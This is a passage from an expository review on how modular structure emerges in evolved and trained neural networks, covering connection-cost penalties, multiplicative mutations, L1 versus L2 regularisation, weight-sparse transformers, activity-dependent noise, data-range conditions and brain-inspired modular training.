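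The form of the connection cost also matters. In the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, a penalty on squared weights favoured the mixed matrix. A fixed penalty per connection favours the modular matrix over the mixed one, because the modular matrix has two connections and the mixed one has four. But a matrix in which both outputs depend only on the first input also solves goal 1 with two connections, so the fixed penalty does not favour the modular matrix over that one.

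### Noise and direct selection for structure

Noise in development is another proposed cause of modularity. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* cites earlier experiments suggesting that modules evolve to protect networks from errors in the step from genes to finished network. Espinosa-Soto tested a related kind of noise by randomly flipping genes in the starting state. Raising the chance of a flip from 1% to 5% increased modularity from 2.01 to 2.64. Noise may expose harmful connections that do damage only from certain starting states. Like sparsity, noise strengthened the effect of selecting for two patterns but was not necessary for it, since modules also evolved without noise.

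Researchers can also reward structure directly. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) compared three such rewards on the retina task. One favoured a high Q, one favoured networks that separated the left inputs from the right, and one favoured networks that divided their inputs differently from the rest of the population. Rewarding Q produced the highest Q, but only 22% of those networks separated left from right, compared with 92% of the networks rewarded for that separation. Clune and colleagues had reached 56% with a connection cost. That comparison is rough because the experiments gave different weight to the aim pursued alongside task performance, but the results show that a high Q does not guarantee the division that suits the task.

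The researchers tried a harder problem, making a simulated six-legged robot walk. They guessed that a good division would group the outputs by type of joint movement, but rewarding networks for this grouping did not help much. Of the networks rewarded for it, 42% adopted it exactly. None of the networks rewarded for high Q did, but they walked about as well. The networks rewarded for variety walked best.

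Ellefsen and colleagues also scrambled the retina task so that it had no separate halves. On this version, rewarding a high Q or the left-right division made networks less accurate than rewarding accuracy alone, while rewarding variety still made them more accurate.

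## The case for sparse weights

Clune and colleagues' connection cost produced modules even when it counted connections and ignored their length. Having few connections may therefore be enough to make a network modular, whatever keeps the number low. Real gene networks do have few connections. In bacteria and yeast, fewer than 1% of the possible regulatory interactions exist. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) argue in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that evolution can produce such sparse networks without a connection cost, because of how mutations work.

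### Mutations that multiply

Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues argue that real mutations come closer to multiplying the strength by a random number. A mutation changes some of the weak chemical bonds between two molecules. Each bond adds to the binding energy, and the interaction's strength depends exponentially on that energy, so adding to the energy multiplies the strength.

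In the simplest simulation, a network consisted of two numbers that had to sum to 1. Additive mutations left the population spread along the whole line of solutions. Multiplicative mutations gathered it near (0, 1) or (1, 0), where one of the numbers is almost zero.

An additive mutation changes a connection's strength by the same amount whether the strength is 0.001 or 1, while a multiplicative mutation changes it in proportion to its current strength. Multiplying by 1.3, for example, turns 1 into 1.3 but turns 0.001 into only 0.0013. A connection that becomes very weak therefore tends to stay weak. Multiplication can also have a bias towards weakness. If multiplying by 0.5 and by 1.5 are equally likely, weak connections accumulate, because undoing a halving takes a doubling, which is rarer. But sparse networks can evolve without this bias, since they also evolved when mutations were equally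 likely to strengthen and weaken a connection.

Friedlander and colleagues then evolved networks with two layers. Signals act on a middle layer, which stands for the proteins that regulate genes, and the middle layer acts on the genes. Each layer is a matrix, and fitness depends on how close the product of the two matrices comes to a goal matrix. Suppose the goal is that each signal affects only its own gene. The network need not be modular to achieve this, because one layer can mix the signals in any reversible way and the other can unmix them, as happens in almost all perfect solutions.

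The networks reached high fitness with both additive and multiplicative mutations, but only multiplicative mutations made them modular, with a separate pathway for each signal. The goal never changed, and there was no penalty for connections.

A network can be sparse without being modular. In a second set of goals, every signal had to affect every gene. Multiplicative mutations still removed as many connections as the goal allowed, which was 6 of the 18 possible connections for three signals and three genes. The result was sparse but had no separate pathways, since the goal ruled them out. Multiplicative mutations therefore remove unnecessary connections, and modules appear only if the connections between the parts are unnecessary. This agrees with Espinosa-Soto's gene networks, in which sparsity alone did not produce modules.

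Very strict selection prevented the effect, because the population could not explore widely enough to find the sparse solutions. Additive mutations also led to sparse networks when connection strengths could not be negative. All of these results come from simulations of linear networks. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment to compare the two kinds of mutation, because real mutations are multiplicative.

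### Why the form of the penalty matters

Gradient descent adds a step to each weight, and the size of the step depends on the slope of the loss, not directly on the size of the weight. It therefore doesn't trap small weights near zero the way multiplicative mutations do. Researchers who want sparse networks usually add a penalty, and the form of the penalty affects how sparse the network becomes.

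Consider a network that must carry two independent signals, x and y, through a middle layer of two units and reproduce them at the output. The units are linear, which means that they pass on the sum of their inputs unchanged. In one solution, each unit carries one signal. In another, the first layer rotates the signals by 45 degrees, so that one unit carries 0.71(x − y) and the other carries 0.71(x + y), and the second layer rotates them back. Both solutions are exactly right. The weights of the first layer are:

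| | Separate channels | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Sum of squares (L2) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 2 | 2.83 |

The second layer has the same sums, so including it doubles every total and leaves the comparison unchanged. An L2 penalty is the same for both solutions, and for a rotation by any angle, so only an L1 penalty favours separate channels.

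The two penalties also affect small weights differently. Suppose λ = 1 and raising a weight from zero would lower the error by 0.5 per unit. An L1 penalty rises by 1 per unit, so the weight stays at exactly zero. An L2 penalty rises at a rate of twice the weight, which is almost nothing near zero, so the weight grows to 0.25. L2 penalties therefore leave many small weights that L1 penalties would set to zero.

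An L1 penalty does not always favour modules, however. Under the first goal in the linear model of Kashtan and colleagues, where both inputs had the same value, the absolute weights sum to 2 in both the modular and the mixed matrix, so the penalty would be the same for each. The penalty favours modules in the example with x and y because the two signals vary independently and the network has to keep both.

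### Weight decay in ReLU networks

The comparison changes again for the units that many real networks use. A ReLU unit passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Take a unit with input weights w and output weights v, and write ‖w‖ for the square root of the sum of the squares of w. For any positive number c:

v × ReLU(w·x) = (v/c) × ReLU(cw·x)

smallest value over c of ½(c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c²) = ‖w‖ × ‖v‖

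Multiplying a unit's input weights w by c and dividing its output weights v by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so training can settle on the c with the smallest penalty. Weight decay therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of ‖w‖ × ‖v‖ over all units in the layer.

*Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) explains why this favours sparsity. Rescaling every unit so that ‖w‖ = 1 turns the penalty into the sum of ‖v‖ over the units. This is like an L1 penalty on whole units instead of single weights, so the best solutions tend to have few active units.

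A network can have few active units without being modular. The penalty depends only on the overall size of a unit's weights, so a unit with one input weight of 1 and a unit with two input weights of 0.71 receive the same penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor units with few connections.

The penalty can also favour sharing units between tasks. Suppose two outputs need the same feature of the input. Two separate units with ‖w‖ = 1 and output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. One shared unit with ‖w‖ = 1 and output weights (1, 1) has a penalty of about 1.41. An L1 penalty favours sharing here too, because the network then needs only one set of input weights. Penalties on weights can thus separate unrelated tasks and merge the parts of tasks that overlap.

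It is also uncertain how often ordinary training finds these sparse solutions. *PathProx* (2022) says that gradient descent with weight decay rarely finds them, and proposes a different training procedure. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks ended up with fewer active units after many training steps.

### Five rules in one network

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether penalties lead a network to divide its work. The network received two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learned five rules at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). It had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, about 195,000 weights, and a separate group of seven outputs for each rule.

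After training, Shi and colleagues set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the outputs for each rule changed. To extract the part of the network that served a rule, they kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. With an L1 penalty, the part for a rule kept most of the network's accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others.

Without an L1 penalty, each part took up nearly the full quarter of the weights and lost some of its accuracy. A weak penalty improved accuracy but left the parts about as large. A stronger penalty, at strength 5, made them much smaller, with accuracy still close to that of the whole network. The smallest part, for a(a + b), had 1.1% of the network's weights.

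An L2 penalty with the same coefficient gave larger, less accurate and less specialised parts. This fits the argument about exact zeros, but the comparison is not quite fair, because squaring a small weight makes it much smaller and the same coefficient can therefore amount to a weaker penalty.

Specialisation depended strongly on depth. Shi and colleagues scored it from 0 (every important weight mattered equally to all five rules) to 1 (each mattered to only one). For the weights leading into the last hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without a penalty and 0.883 at a penalty strength of 5, and doubling the strength to 10 did not raise it further. The weights leading into the first hidden layer stayed comparatively unspecialised whatever the penalty.

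Shi and colleagues suggest that the early layers compute features that several rules need, while the later layers produce signals that are easier to separate. The task's design may also contribute. Each rule has its own outputs, so a unit just before the outputs can serve a single rule by losing its connections to the other rules' outputs.

They then tried to reuse the parts without further training. To compute a(a + b), they fed a and b to the addition part, rounded its outputs to 0 or 1, and passed the result to the multiplication part together with a. In a second arrangement, the parts for a² and ab ran in parallel, and the addition part combined their results. At strengths 5 and 10, both arrangements matched or exceeded the original network's accuracy on a(a + b).

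This is good evidence that the parts do separate jobs, since each one still worked when its input came from another part. But the arrangements also worked without any sparsity penalty, using much larger parts, so sparsity made the parts compact but reuse did not depend on it. Accuracy here is the share of output digits that are right, and a network can get at least half of those by guessing. The original networks sometimes got only 78% of the digits of a(a + b) right, so they are a modest standard to match.

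The method gave similar results with logical rules, pairs of handwritten digits and a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In every case, Shi and colleagues had chosen the rules in advance and given each its own outputs. It is not yet known whether the same parts would appear if nobody had defined the tasks beforehand.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Language models are a harder test, because their training text does not come divided into tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Training included ordinary weight decay, but a separate rule produced the zeros. After each training step, the program kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. It kept all of them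 at first, then steadily fewer over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The program also mildly limited activity, to 1 in 4 units in most places in the network.

Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit held at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

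The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (units or channels) and 9 connections. One unit in an early layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between places in the text, uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

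A circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correct predictions like this are better evidence for an explanation than the small size of a circuit.

A small circuit is not necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that in more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Sparse training seems to reduce the number of units that each task depends on, but it only partly meets the other requirement of functional modularity, that different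 tasks depend on different units.

### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Gao and colleagues obtained both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, since this allows more possible arrangements of the connections.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little when scattered entries are zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding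 AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

### Are the small circuits real?

Searching for the smallest circuit can give misleading results. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a phrase with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model would learn this from stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the corresponding real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 nodes.

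With so many units to remove, the search can find combinations that happen to produce the desired answer, whether or not the full model works that way. In another test, many of the circuits failed on sentences that the full model usually got right. Drori set removed units to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller circuits and may have made the problem worse. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, but that this does not settle whether sparse training is promising.

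In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by removing one weight at a time and recording where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking", and the researchers checked the rule on new text.

Short, reliable rules described 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and about 10% in a sparse model trained on stories. They described only 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the story model, and 0.4% in another dense model. Sparse training therefore seems to give individual connections clearer functions, and this evidence does not depend on the disputed search. Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had no such rule.

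## The case for noise, energy limits and the range of the data

A penalty on a connection's weight is the same whether or not the connection ever carries a signal. But activity has drawbacks too, because a neuron uses energy whenever it fires and its firing rate fluctuates more when the rate is high. Two recent theories penalise activity, and in both, whether units separate depends partly on the data. A third line of work finds specialised units without any such penalty, provided the input has a simple form.

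### Noise that grows with activity

In earlier work, circuits of logic gates evolved modules when random errors flipped their bits. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) asked whether noise would also produce modules in networks trained by gradient descent. Their network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output had to compute its own randomly generated function of its own input. The network could do this with four separate pathways, or by mixing the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later.

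During training, the program added random noise to each unit's activity h, with variance σ²|h|^α. The exponent α sets how the noise depends on activity:

- With α = 0, every unit has the same amount of noise.
- With α = 1, the variance is proportional to activity. This is Poisson noise, which describes some real neurons well.
- With α = 2, the typical size of the noise is proportional to activity.

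Qian and colleagues then grouped the units by where their incoming connections came from. They found four clear groups, one for each function, when α was 1 or 2, and none when α was 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the average squared error by

extra loss = σ² × sum over connections of W² |h|^α

where W is the weight of a connection leaving a hidden unit and h is that unit's activity. If α = 0, then |h|^α is 1 for every unit, and the formula becomes an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which does not favour separate channels.

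The earlier example of two signals, x and y, shows what changes when α is larger. The table gives the extra loss, in units of σ², when two linear units carry the signals separately or rotated by 45 degrees:

| | x = 1, y = 0: separate | x = 1, y = 0: rotated | x = 1, y = 1: separate | x = 1, y = 1: rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α = 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| α = 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

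With α = 2, the two solutions are still equally good. With α = 1, separate channels are better when only one signal is on and worse when both are on equally, so the result depends on the data. This matches the experiments, in which a linear network trained with α = 2 had dense connections and no modules, while a linear network with Poisson noise separated its inputs when only one of them was non-zero at a time.

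So the modules that appeared with α = 2 in the main experiment must depend on the network being nonlinear. Qian and colleagues could not solve the nonlinear case exactly, but their approximate formula predicts weaker modules for units whose output flattens out at high input, because noise then has less effect. As predicted, networks with such units were less modular than networks with ReLU units.

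Adding the formula to the loss as a penalty, summed over all layers, produced modules even without the noise, while an L2 penalty did not. A penalty on squared activity alone also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because a unit with very small outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty when active, so it can come back into use.

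Dropout, a common training method that switches off units at random, adds noise with a variance proportional to h², so it resembles the case of α = 2. Switching off 5% of units at a time also led to modular connections.

The penalty still allowed the network to combine signals where the task required it. In one test, the correct answer required combining two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The network combined them in its first layer and kept four separate pathways after that. When the task required combining two of the outputs instead, the network did so only in its last layer.

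### The cost in accuracy and data

Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, even when Qian and colleagues switched the noise off for testing. They chose σ = 0.1 for the main experiment because it roughly balanced the two effects.

Modules also need a lot of data to appear. A network can learn that the first output doesn't depend on the second input only if its training data include examples that lie close together and differ in that input. Nearby examples become rare as the number of inputs grows. If each input's range has to be divided into four intervals, for instance, four inputs give 256 combinations of intervals and eight give 65,536. In the experiments, the number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. A network built with separate pathways from the start would avoid most of this data requirement, since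 it would only have to learn several functions of one input each.

With enough data, networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noise than networks trained with an L2 penalty. In a mixed network, the influence of irrelevant inputs has to cancel out exactly, and noise disrupts the cancellation.

The evidence on generalisation is less direct. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign, and tested them on examples with opposite signs. Networks with a separate pathway for each input usually did about as well on the new examples as on the training examples, while fully connected networks did much worse. But the separate pathways were built in by hand, so the experiment does not show whether modules produced by noise or the penalty would have the same effect. Even with built-in pathways, about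 2 or 3 runs in 20 settled on a different function that fitted the training examples but failed on the new ones.

### When separate units save energy

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived an exact condition for a simpler network. Their linear autoencoder turns a set of variables into the activity of a larger set of units, then reads the variables back out without error. Activity can never be negative, like the firing rate of a neuron. Among all the networks that meet these requirements, the best one minimises

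average squared activity + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The question is whether each unit in this best network depends on only one variable.

Because a unit's activity cannot fall below zero, the energy needed for mixing depends on how low the mixed sum can go. Suppose a unit carries s₁ + s₂. If this sum can fall to −2, the unit needs a constant of 2 added to its activity, which uses energy on every example. If the sum never falls below −1, a constant of 1 is enough.

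For two variables, the best network gives each unit a single variable if and only if

(lowest w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂ × (average of s₁s₂) > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Both variables are measured from their averages, with signs chosen so that neither one's lowest value is farther from zero than its highest. The left side is the energy of a mixed unit and the right side is the energy of two separate units, leaving out the terms they share. If the inequality fails for even one pair of weights, some units in the best network are mixed. With more variables, the condition has the same form and more terms.

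The weight penalty λ does not appear in the condition because penalizing squared weights does not favor mixing, and the penalty on activity determines whether mixing occurs.

Two small datasets show the effect of a missing corner. In both, each variable ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero, and the two variables are uncorrelated:

| | All four corners | One corner missing |
|---|---|---|
| Values of (s₁, s₂) | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, 1) twice, (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0) twice, (0, −1) twice |
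| Lowest s₁ + s₂ | −2 | −1 |
| Average squared activity of one mixed unit | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average squared activity of two separate units | 4 | 3.5 |

Separate units use less energy than the mixed unit when the data include all four corners, but more when the corner (−1, −1) is missing. Although the mixed unit cannot convey both variables by itself, a network with spare units can then save energy by moving part of its code onto it.

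The condition can also be checked on a plot of one variable against the other, with a rubber band stretched around the points. For these two datasets, the best network has separate units if the band encloses a circle of radius 1 around the centre. A square with all its corners encloses the circle. The second dataset lacks a corner, so the band runs straight from (−1, 0) to (0, −1) and cuts through the circle. If the missing corner were small enough, the band would still enclose the circle, so a dataset can lack a few extreme combinations and still favour separate units. For correlated variables, the circle becomes an ellipse.

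Statistical independence is therefore sufficient for separate units but not necessary. Suppose the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each make up 40% of the data, and the other two corners 10% each. The variables are strongly correlated, but separate units still use less energy because the range of the data includes all four corners.

The argument may also explain part of the result with α = 2 in nonlinear networks. The penalty there multiplies squared activity by squared outgoing weights, so a ReLU unit that needs a large constant to stay active will incur a large penalty. The inputs in that experiment varied independently over their whole range, so every combination of extreme values could occur.

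### Tests of the range condition

In the linear autoencoder, removing a single example turned separate units into mixed ones. Dorrell and colleagues then tried nonlinear networks, to which the proof does not apply. One network received an 81-pixel image with one pixel lit and had to report which of nine regions the lit pixel was in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). The hidden layer had 25 ReLU units, with penalties on activity and weights.

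When the training images included every combination of what and where, different units represented each. Removing images from one corner of the table of combinations made units mix the two, but removing only one image did not. Removing images along the diagonals, including one from each corner, did not cause mixing. Without the energy penalties and the limit on negative activity, units mixed what and where even when every combination was present.

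An autoencoder for three variables and a larger one for realistic images gave similar results. Removing examples from the corners of the data's range reduced modularity much more than removing examples from the middle or adding correlations that kept the corners.

Dorrell and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, to produce two waves at once. If one wave is exactly twice as fast as the other, the fast wave is at its peak whenever the slow one is at its lowest point. The two are never at their lowest together, so a corner of the range of combinations is missing, and the networks mixed the waves in the same units. If the ratio of the speeds is irrational, the waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination, and the networks used separate units for each wave. They also used separate units for ratios such as 3 to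 2, where the missing corners are too small to matter.

The theory may also resolve a disagreement between two 2019 studies of real brains. Both examined how rewards affect grid cells, which are cells in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of a regular lattice of positions. In one study, the cells continued to represent position alone, while in the other their firing patterns shifted towards the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments. But in the first, animals sometimes searched for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of reward and position could occur. In the second, the possible reward positions stayed fixed for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations.

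Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a recurrent network that tracked its own position and its distance from a reward. Separate units coded the two variables as long as some rooms had randomly placed rewards, and units mixed them only when every room had fixed rewards. The simulation explains two results that were already known. A stronger test would be to predict how cells in the same animals change when the placement of rewards changes.

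The theory also gives a reason to be careful when classifying neurons as mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit came to represent one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units for the third encoded a mixture of the other two.

The main weakness is the assumption that the network reproduces every variable exactly. Dorrell and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the four corners of a square, with one corner making up only 1% of the data. The units encoded the two variables separately when errors were penalized heavily, but with a lighter penalty the network ignored the rare corner and its units mixed the variables. Real data contain many rare combinations, and whether they count as part of the data's range depends on how heavily errors on them are penalized.

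### Tasks that depend on context

Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied problems in which the right response to an object depends on the situation. For example, a shopper should choose a ripe banana to eat now but a less ripe one to eat later in the week. A readout that only adds up ripeness and context cannot get both cases right. One solution is for some units to be active only when shopping for now and others only when shopping for later, so that each group can apply its own rule.

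The networks in the study received three features that mattered to the decision, four that did not, and a signal showing which of two contexts applied. Each network had a hidden layer of 200 ReLU units and learned between one and twenty yes-or-no tasks. Each task had one randomly chosen rule for the first context and another for the second. The study's description of training lists no penalty on activity or weights.

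Johnston and Fusi varied how the input represented the features. In the lowest-dimensional input, each feature had its own direction. In the highest-dimensional input, each of the 256 combinations of seven two-valued features and two contexts had its own direction. The remaining inputs were blends of these two.

With low-dimensional input, but not with high-dimensional input, the hidden layer developed groups of units that were active in one context and nearly silent in the other. The number of tasks did not affect this result, but it did affect whether the contexts occupied different subspaces. A later version of the paper, *When and why modular representations emerge*, extends the claim about low-dimensional input to complex behaviour in general.

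Johnston and Fusi explain the result by the relative speed of two ways of learning. A high-dimensional input already has a direction for every combination, so a readout can learn the right answer for each one without reorganising the units by context. With a low-dimensional input, the network has to build the separation itself. When the input is a blend of the two, the network should learn in whichever way is faster.

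Separate networks were trained on each component of a blended input to compare how quickly they learned. Specialised units began to disappear at about the point where the high-dimensional component became faster to learn from. Adding irrelevant features multiplied the number of combinations, which slowed learning from that component, and specialised units then survived in a wider range of blends. Larger starting weights also shifted the point at which the specialised units disappeared.

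Specialisation had advantages and disadvantages. Networks trained on low-dimensional input learned a new context faster when it reused the rules of an old one, while networks trained on the highest-dimensional input learned faster when the new context had unrelated rules.

### How the three accounts compare

| | Qian and colleagues | Dorrell and colleagues | Johnston and Fusi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a module | Units take their input from the same source | A unit's activity depends on one variable | A unit is active in only one context |
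| Pressure towards modules | Noise that grows with activity, or an equivalent penalty | An energy cost on activity that cannot be negative | The need to apply different rules in different contexts |
| Condition on the data | Enough examples to show which inputs are irrelevant | Enough of the extreme combinations | Features that mostly have their own directions in the input |

The first two accounts fit together well because both penalize activity and suggest that modules become harder to obtain as the number of variables grows. The autoencoder is guaranteed to form separate units if the data include every corner, but the number of corners doubles with each variable, reaching 1,024 with ten variables. It would be easy to test the connection by removing a corner from the data for the four-function task and checking whether the pathways merge.

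Johnston and Fusi's result is harder to reconcile with the other two. In the what-and-where task, every combination has its own pixel, so the input is as high-dimensional as possible. Johnston and Fusi's account would predict no specialised units, yet units for what and where did separate. The energy penalties are a likely reason, because the units mixed without them. If so, only networks trained without such penalties need low-dimensional input to develop specialised units. But the tasks also differ, since reporting what and where does not involve switching rules. Adding an activity penalty to the context-dependent networks would show whether the penalties or the tasks explain the different results.

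Some of the conflict is about what counts as a module. A unit that responds to ripeness only when the shopper is buying for later is specialised by Johnston and Fusi's measure, but mixed by Dorrell and colleagues' definition, because its activity depends on both ripeness and context.

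## Training with a penalty on connection length

Clune and colleagues penalized long connections more than short ones in their evolved networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied a similar idea to gradient descent and called it brain-inspired modular training. They start from the observation that reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither an artificial network's error nor the usual penalties on its weights. In a brain, the order matters because it affects how long the connections have to be.

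### The penalty and the swaps

The method gives every unit a position. In the simplest version, each layer is a row of evenly spaced units, and the length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two units plus the gap between the rows. Training minimises

total loss = error on the task + λ × sum over connections of (length × |weight|)

with a similar term for the constants that the network adds to each unit's input. If the horizontal distances are set to zero, every connection has the same length and the formula becomes an ordinary L1 penalty.

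Gradient descent can shrink a long connection, but it cannot move the units at its ends. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with each pair at positions 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.1 between rows. The left output should be twice the left input, and the right output twice the right input. The network already does this, but the left signal passes through the right hidden unit and the right signal through the left one. Each signal travels over a connection with weight 1 and then one with weight 2. All four connections have length 1.1, so the penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

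1.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 6.6

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, makes every connection vertical:

0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.6

The outputs are exactly the same as before.

Gradient descent would not find this arrangement on its own. To reroute the left signal, it would have to grow a connection from the left input to the left hidden unit. But that unit still feeds the right output, so the new connection would cause errors there and add to the penalty, and training would push it back to zero. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applies the method to recurrent networks, notes that without swaps, a network that starts out accurate but has long connections would largely keep them.

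Every 200 training steps, the program ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights. For each of the top 6 or 30 units, depending on the task, it makes the swap within the layer that lowers the penalty most, if any swap lowers it. Trying every order of the units is impossible, since even 20 units have more than two billion billion orders.

Swaps affect modularity indirectly, by changing which connections the penalty shrinks next. A swap itself leaves Q unchanged, because Q doesn't depend on position. In the example, the two signals already had separate pathways before the swap.

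### Small tasks with visible structure

Liu and colleagues compared the full method with simpler penalties on one small problem, computing x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. A plain L1 penalty made the network fairly sparse but not modular. The full method produced two parallel modules, and the network's error was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with plain L1.

They then tested the method on eight tasks, this time comparing it only with ordinary training:

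| Task | Structure that appeared | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with independent parts | Two separate modules | Error 0.0058 | Error 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts | Three shared units | Error 0.000011 | Error 0.000085 |
| Formula with an intermediate step | One unit for that step | Error 0.00012 | Error 0.0013 |
| Two interlocking crescents of points | Six useful hidden units | 100% correct | 100% correct |
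| Addition modulo 59 | Three parallel modules | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Combining permutations | Nine active input units | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Small transformer | Few active units | Error 0.000072 | Error 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Sparse, local connections | 98.5% correct | 98.0% correct |

In the first task, one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, and the network split into a separate part for each output. In the second, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and the network computed each square once and reused it. In the third, the output was the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and the only active unit in one layer tracked the sum under the square root. The errors rose about eightfold on the second task and elevenfold on the third but stayed small, and Liu and colleagues call the loss of performance modest.

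The crescent network was so sparse that it misclassified some points when any one of its main weights was removed. In modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 59, removing one of the three modules cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence for the same answer. Liu and colleagues liken the modules to voters in a majority decision, but a majority vote among three should often survive the loss of one voter. The connections to the output also differed noticeably between runs when the starting weights were randomly changed by about one millionth.

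For permutations of four objects, there are nine active units, the same as the number of entries in a 3 × 3 matrix that can represent each permutation. But the best linear fit between the matrix entries and the units' activity left 56% of that activity unexplained, so the resemblance doesn't go much further than the number.

The transformer received one example of multiplication by an unknown number w, then had to multiply a new input by w. No single unit encoded w, but some pairs of units encoded it together. The digit network's units were arranged in three dimensions to match the images. This network dropped connections from the blank pixels at the edges and placed the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other.

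Liu and colleagues identified most of these structures by looking at drawings of the networks. Each line's thickness shows the size of a weight relative to the largest weight in its layer, so weak connections are present but too thin to see. Placing related units side by side also makes a network look more modular without changing how its units are connected. Liu and colleagues did not report a modularity score or compare the networks with random networks of the same density.

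Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the method makes circuits easier to find automatically in a digit classifier. The circuit for detecting closed loops, which distinguish an 8 from a 3, was 98.6% sparse, compared with 95.5% under plain L1. It also distinguished the digits slightly better (97.0% against 96.1%) and reproduced the full network's outputs more closely. For the circuit that detects straight lines, the difference in how closely it reproduced the outputs was within the margin of error. The search took about 94 seconds with either penalty, and swapping neurons raised the memory needed for training by about half.

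### Modules in reinforcement-learning agents

A stronger test is to disable a suspected module and see what the system does. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), using agents that learned by trial and error to move around small grids. In one of the three tasks, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. In the other two, it had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, and one of these was in three dimensions. The network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 units.

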